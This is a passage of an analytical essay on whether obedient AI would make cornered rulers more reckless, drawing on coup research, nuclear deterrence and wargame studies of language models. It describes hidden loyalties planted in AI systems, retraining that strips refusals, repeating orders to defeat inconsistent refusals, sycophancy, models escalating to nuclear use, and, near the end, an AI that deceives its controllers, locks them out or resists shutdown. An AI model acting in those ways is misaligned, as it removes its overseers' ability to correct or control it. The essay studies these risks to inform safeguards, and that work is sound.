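Wrecking a country's industry by hand takes thousands of people, so even a small rate of refusal will make the plan fail in some places. A nuclear launch needs far fewer people, and they are the ones the armed forces have screened most carefully. Replacing any of them with obedient AI would further reduce the number of people who could refuse.

The formula applies only if one refusal stops everything, which is often untrue. Five crews in separate bunkers control each squadron of American Minuteman missiles, and any two of them can launch the whole squadron. This keeps an enemy from preventing a launch by destroying a few bunkers, but it also means that at least four crews would have to refuse. If each crew has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, that happens about 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent if one refusal were enough. Other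 squadrons and submarines would still fire. Refusal is most effective near the top, where every order has to pass through the same few people.

A ruler who has time can also replace anyone who refuses. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. Robert Bork, who was next in line, fired the prosecutor that evening. If an order needs five people and each is 20 per cent likely to refuse, the chance of stopping it is 67 per cent. That chance drops to about 18 per cent if the ruler can replace each refuser once with someone equally likely to refuse.

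### Why refusals are not independent

The calculation also treats the five people's decisions as independent. In practice they have usually had the same training and see the same information, so a convincing false warning would fool most of them, and an obviously insane order might trouble them all.

Suppose that half of all orders look justified, and each person refuses these only 2 per cent of the time, while the other half look mad, and each person refuses these 38 per cent of the time. Each person still refuses 20 per cent of orders on average, but the five together now stop only about 50 per cent, and most of the orders they let through look justified. A ruler who can control what his subordinates believe can make a mad order look justified. If all five always decide alike, they stop only 20 per cent of orders, the same as one person would.

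In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one standard version, 26 out of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum shock. Only 4 out of 40 did so when two other participants, who were secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer had only a supporting task, 37 out of 40 continued to the end. Conditions in a laboratory differ from those in a missile bunker, but the results suggest that one open refusal can lead to others, and that dividing a job into small parts makes each person less likely to refuse.

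Independent judgement is easier for someone who can see something the others cannot. Arkhipov may have been calmer than Savitsky, but he was also still on the tower, where he could see the American signal lamp. If both men had gone below before the Americans signalled their message, Arkhipov would have had much less evidence to argue from.

Rulers can make it dangerous for people who doubt an order to find each other. By Choltitz's account, he and General Hans Speidel, Model's chief of staff, both thought the order to ruin Paris was mad, but the Gestapo was probably listening to their telephone call. So Choltitz solemnly reported that he had put three tons of dynamite in Notre-Dame and was going to blow up the Eiffel Tower, and Speidel took some time to realise he was joking. Choltitz also discouraged doubts among his own staff. When an officer suggested a retreat that same day, Choltitz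 assembled the others and told them he would force anyone who disobeyed him into line at gunpoint.

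## What would change if a cornered ruler commanded powerful AI?

Hitler's orders to ruin Paris and then Germany failed largely because carrying them out took thousands of people, many of whom expected to outlive him. AI that obeyed its controller without objection could do some of their jobs. Perimeter can only launch nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack, but a more general system might plan a war, run the arms factories, watch the population and guard the ruler.

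No ruler has yet faced defeat while commanding powerful AI. The evidence about what such a ruler might do comes from earlier rulers, formal models and simulations, and some of the claims rest on argument alone.

### Fewer people would have to agree

Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, has so far needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. If AI can do their work, a single leader or a small group could take or hold power without them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

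The paper warns of three routes to such a takeover. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A ruler about to lose power needs the same cooperation as a plotter who wants to take it. In the earlier table, an order that needed 20 people, each 20 per cent likely to refuse, had a 99 per cent chance of failing. If AI that always obeys replaces 18 of those people, the chance falls to 36 per cent.

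Good evidence shows that rulers and plotters need other people's cooperation. The August 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. It is only a forecast that AI will be able to replace such troops and that rulers will let it. Even a heavily automated army would employ people who could withhold fuel or cut the power, and a suspicious ruler may not trust machines he doesn't understand.

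The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a similar worry in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). They imagine future AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people can. If that AI is also aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its controllers want, those controllers could dominate everyone else. The philosophers doubt that any human could be trusted with so much power.

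They also distinguish two kinds of alignment. A statically aligned system keeps the goals its controllers had when it was aligned, while a dynamically aligned one adjusts its goals as theirs change. In 1940 Hitler wanted German industry to flourish, but in March 1945 he ordered its destruction. A system statically aligned with him in 1940 might have resisted that order, while a dynamically aligned one would have followed it.

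AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite research in which a tiny amount of further training removed this behaviour. Ordinary users can usually only try to trick a model with clever wording, but anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can retrain it. A ruler who forces a company to hand over the weights could therefore retrain the model to stop refusing, just as its developer could. The research is good evidence about recent language models, but its findings may not hold for much more capable systems.

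Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules against AI helping with coups, inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions. Governments would have to adopt these limits early, because a ruler who already feels cornered has little reason to accept them.

### Could a ruler outlive the disaster?

Governments have long built bunkers for their leaders, but a bunker needs guards, cooks, doctors and mechanics. Once money and law stop working, the guards have no obvious reason to keep obeying. The American writer Douglas Rushkoff wrote in 2018 that five wealthy men had consulted him about surviving a collapse of civilisation. They asked how to keep control of their guards and wondered whether robots could replace them.

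A working refuge lowers L, the ruler's loss from disaster. The ruler in the earlier example, who loses 4 by backing down, has a break-even risk of 50 per cent when L is 9. If he comes to believe that he would probably survive the disaster because he has obedient machines, and L falls to 5, he will accept a risk of up to 83 per cent.

A ruler who believed AI and robots would keep him safe in his bunker might gamble on a catastrophe even though he would probably be wrong. Advanced chips come from a supply chain that crosses many countries, and robots need electricity and spare parts. A nuclear war followed by famine would destroy much of what keeps AI running. His chances would be better if the disaster killed people but left power stations and factories standing, or if machines could one day maintain themselves. No actual case has tested this reasoning.

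### Would fear of a rival's lead make waiting costlier?

A ruler may also feel cornered in peacetime if he thinks a rival will soon have AI that gives it lasting dominance. Let h be the chance that this happens while he waits, and C what he would lose if it did. Waiting then costs him h × C on average, and he prefers a dangerous step, such as an attack or a reckless AI project, while its risk of disaster is below:

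(B + h × C) / (B + L)

This assumes that the step brings victory unless disaster comes first. With B at 1, and C and L both at 9, the break-even risk is 19 per cent if the rival has a 10 per cent chance of taking the lead, and 55 per cent if that chance is 50 per cent.

Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1941. After the United States cut off Japan's oil, every month of waiting weakened the navy. The leaders attacked Pearl Harbor even though several of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

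The estimate of h can also be badly wrong. In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. During the Second World War the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the American project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, and almost nobody followed him.

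These cases show that fear of a rival can speed up weapons programmes and sometimes start wars. Nobody has started a war over AI. A rival's progress in AI may be harder to judge than the size of its missile arsenal, because an important discovery can fit in a few computer files.

### Using AI that he may not control

A losing ruler might deploy an AI system even though its makers warn that they may not be able to control it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the danger of losing control as seriously as misuse. A highly capable system with the wrong goals might seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. They see some merit in the objections that seeking extreme power might not be worth the trouble for most goals, and that an AI may act on a set of habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. But they think a serious risk remains, and they admit that the discussion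 is speculative.

The ruler can treat losing control of the AI like any other disaster. With the same losses of 4 for defeat and 9 for disaster, he will deploy the system at up to a 50 per cent risk of losing control, provided it otherwise wins him the war. If the loss from disaster is raised to 999 to count everyone's losses, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent.

In the last months of the Second World War, German engineers rushed to build the Natter, a vertically launched rocket interceptor. Its first crewed launch, on 1 March 1945, killed the pilot within about a minute. This is a small example of lower safety standards in a losing war, but the danger fell on a test pilot and not on Hitler, so we can learn little from it about risks to the ruler himself.

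Some people in a race have been far more cautious than the formula allows. In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project worried briefly that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the early work, told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Hans Bethe, who did the calculations, denied that anyone had used such a figure, and Compton gave his account after the danger had turned out not to exist.

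*A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by then. Smaller research projects continued, so the company gave up less time than it appeared to. Its decision shows that a competitor in the AI race will sometimes wait, but Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, so it was hardly cornered.

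### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If every government fears that a rival will reach dominance first, perhaps each can threaten to stop the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes this and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

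A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance could first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs or damage its equipment through cyberattacks. If that failed, it could attack openly and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because every government would expect such sabotage, none would gain by trying to race ahead alone. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that something like this already exists, since AI projects are easy to sabotage. It recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable by agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance.

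MAIM partly avoids the credibility problem of nuclear threats, because a cyberattack would probably not kill the leader who ordered it. The threat also targets something rulers value for reasons other than survival, so it might deter a ruler who does not fear death.

RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued soon after the MAIM proposal appeared that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Unlike mutual assured destruction, which discourages attack, they argued, MAIM gives each side a reason to attack early. They also doubted that sabotage could reliably stop a project spread across many sites. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, stressed how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. A government might miss a breakthrough and act too late, or attack over one that never happened.

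Suppose a ruler would lose 9 units of value if his rival became dominant, and expects to lose 2 on average if he orders sabotage, mainly because of the risk of retaliation. If sabotage always works, he gains by ordering it once he thinks there is more than a 22 per cent chance that the rival is about to succeed. If it works half the time, the threshold is 44 per cent. In either case, he would sometimes attack a project that posed no threat.

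Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect knowledge. Large AI projects are difficult to hide from spies because they need huge data centres and thousands of employees. That is true of the biggest projects today, but it will be less true if better methods allow smaller projects to do the same work.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes give mixed evidence about whether sabotage works. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued its programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. Neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States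 could if its data centres were attacked.

The proposal is weakest against a cornered ruler. If he believes that only AI can save him, a threat to destroy his data centres is close to a threat to his life. He may respond by hiding the project, speeding it up, or striking first at whoever might sabotage it.

### How governments weighed the race in late 2026

When the heads of leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused, putting the race with China for AI leadership ahead of the dangers, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Garekar thought significant safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a major incident.

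Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with the companies. The vice president praised the choice to work with them instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). A new federal Super Intelligence Force is supposed to keep America in the lead. These measures apply to what the companies do and leave a president free to use the resulting AI as he likes.

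The two governments also began to talk. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that they expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

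A hotline for AI incidents could serve a similar purpose to the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. If a Chinese system attacked an American network by mistake, Beijing could say so before Washington retaliated. Washington would still have to believe the explanation, and a ruler who had ordered the attack could use the same hotline to claim it was a mistake.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official news agency reported more vaguely that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes the two countries as still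 competing for AI supremacy despite the understanding. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Trump rejected any global regulation of AI at the same summit, though he conceded that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling.

Most other nuclear-armed states have made similar promises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine as having said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It includes Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz did not. The other two are Israel and North Korea, and North Korea's law on automatic retaliation suggests that it may not keep humans in control.

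Human control guards against a machine starting a war by mistake, but it does much less to stop a ruler who wants a war, because he is the human in control. Obedient AI that waits for his order and then carries it out across an entire army would comply with the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it. A promise to require several people's approval for such an order would be stronger, but neither government has offered one.

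The thaw also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that while the two of them were in charge, they were "never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They met amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Those restrictions slow China's progress, but if Chinese leaders conclude that they are falling permanently behind, the restrictions also give them more reason to act soon.

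### How AI could make a ruler more careful

AI might prevent some crises by giving leaders better information. In Powell's model, leaders with a more accurate picture of their rival's resolve would settle many disputes before either side raised the risk. AI could also compare sensor readings faster than a tired officer, and might have exposed the 1983 false alarm sooner. In 1962, better intelligence about the warheads in Cuba would probably have frightened the advisers who wanted to invade.

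But the same sensors could track missile trucks and submarines that now survive by hiding. A ruler who thought the enemy could find all his weapons would have a reason to fire early. Removing accidents could also weaken the fear that discourages conventional wars.

A warning from an AI system also helps only if the ruler listens to it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five AI assistants tended to tailor their answers to what users already believed, partly because the people who rated answers during training often preferred agreement. Speer gave Hitler his bleak forecast, but a ruler who dislikes such a forecast from an AI system can have engineers retrain the system.

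The most promising argument for AI is that it could lower C, what a ruler loses by backing down. If AI surveillance made a coup almost impossible, he could give up a province or a missile base without fearing for his life, much as Goemans's more secure dictators could accept a modest defeat. The table compares this with AI that protects him from the disaster itself, with B at 1 and assuming that holding firm wins unless disaster comes first.

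| What AI does for the ruler | C | L | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 9 | 50% |
| Makes his hold on power safer | 1 | 9 | 20% |
| Makes disaster easier for him to survive | 4 | 5 | 83% |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 33% |

On these figures, AI that secures the ruler's office makes him more cautious, even if he also has a better bunker. This result depends on the figures chosen and on the assumption that he wants nothing more than he has. Surveillance strong enough to secure his office would also keep a murderous dictator in power for life. It would not help a ruler who faced an invading army instead of a coup, and it might make a neighboring ruler feel less secure.

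### What did AI models do in simulated nuclear crises?

A ruler might also ask AI for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

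Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included a rule that gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more violent. Only the side whose action had escalated knew it was an accident.

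The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack, or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes suggest that it chose all-out war, but Payne says in the main text that it did not. It still accepted the risk of all-out war. If each nuclear move carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident, ten of them carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

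None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times. Threats rarely worked, and after a nuclear-level action the opponent reduced its own level of violence only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of its games against other models. In one game about the survival of its regime, it held back for most of 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign, which an accident escalated into all-out war.

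That looks like a cornered ruler gambling for resurrection, but the deadline may not have caused it. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, including the ones about regime survival and a feared first strike, so he could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of its scenario.

The rules probably explain some of the aggression too. In each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and enough territory won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have lost ground. In some scenarios, the leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again. Real leaders who concede sometimes get something in return, as Khrushchev did in 1962.

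Jensen and colleagues tested eight models in a benchmark published in August 2026. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times. In the escalation scenarios, it had to recommend one of five actions, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of these answers, and either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. On average, they did so in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the two countries' real policies.

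GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games. The two studies' results differ less than they appear to, because Payne's figures count games and the other study's count single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games that long. The remaining difference probably comes from Payne's rules and from an opponent that kept retaliating.

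The benchmark also included a rough test of desperation. In some versions, the researchers added two sentences, one saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and the next raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. The additions made three of the eight models clearly more likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the researchers could not tell which one caused the increase.

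Neither study shows what a human ruler would do. The models had no lives or families to lose and no experience of exhaustion. They were trained on text, much of it by strategists who discuss nuclear weapons calmly, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a war game between the United States and China.

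The studies are more informative about the advice a ruler might receive. Payne's models produced fluent, confident explanations of their moves, which a frightened leader could have used to justify escalating. The explanations included no proposal to give anything up. But these were general-purpose models in artificial games, companies have since released newer ones, and a system that a government had built and tested for crises might produce different advice.

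### What if the AI could refuse?

An AI system that declined catastrophic orders could replace some of the restraint lost when automation takes over from human officers. Unlike them, it would have no career to protect and no relatives for the secret police to threaten. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that alignment need not mean obedience to one person. If an AI system served the interests of everyone its actions affected, its controller could not simply turn it against other people.

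Current models rarely refused to give advice in the benchmark. The model with the most refusals, GLM-4.7, explicitly refused 5 times in more than 47,000 answers. Recommending a strike in an exercise is easier than launching one, so this does not settle how a model would respond to a real order. The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

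A ruler could exploit inconsistent refusals by repeating the order. If a system refuses an order 80 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent, there is about an 89 per cent chance that it will comply at least once in ten attempts. Engineers would have to make refusals consistent and hard to train away, which they have not yet managed.

An enemy who expected an AI system to refuse to retaliate might think a first strike was safe, but even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. In the earlier example, an attacker loses on average once that chance passes 10 per cent, so a system that refused eight times out of ten would still deter an attacker who wanted to survive.

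Deciding who should write the rules is harder. If a company decides which orders an army's AI may refuse, its executives can veto an elected government's orders. Davidson and his colleagues worry that someone could build a secret loyalty into such a system, and a programmed refusal to obey the president might be part of a coup. A system could also be wrong about the facts. An enemy might use false reports to make it mistake a lawful defence for a massacre.

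The most serious worry is that an AI system might do more than refuse. If its makers teach it that it must prevent a catastrophe, it may conclude that it should deceive its controllers, lock them out or resist being switched off. It would then closely resemble the misaligned AI that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear, even if its intentions were good. If every unit runs a copy of the same model, a single error of judgement could paralyse a whole army or turn it against its commanders.

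Designers could reduce these risks by limiting the system's response to refusing the order and reporting the refusal to several people the ruler does not control. Humans would remain free to switch the system off or do the job themselves. A cornered ruler would then have to find enough people willing to carry out the order without it. This protection works only if there are still people who know how, so an army that wanted it would have to keep training them. The army would also have to prevent the ruler from buying a more obedient system elsewhere.
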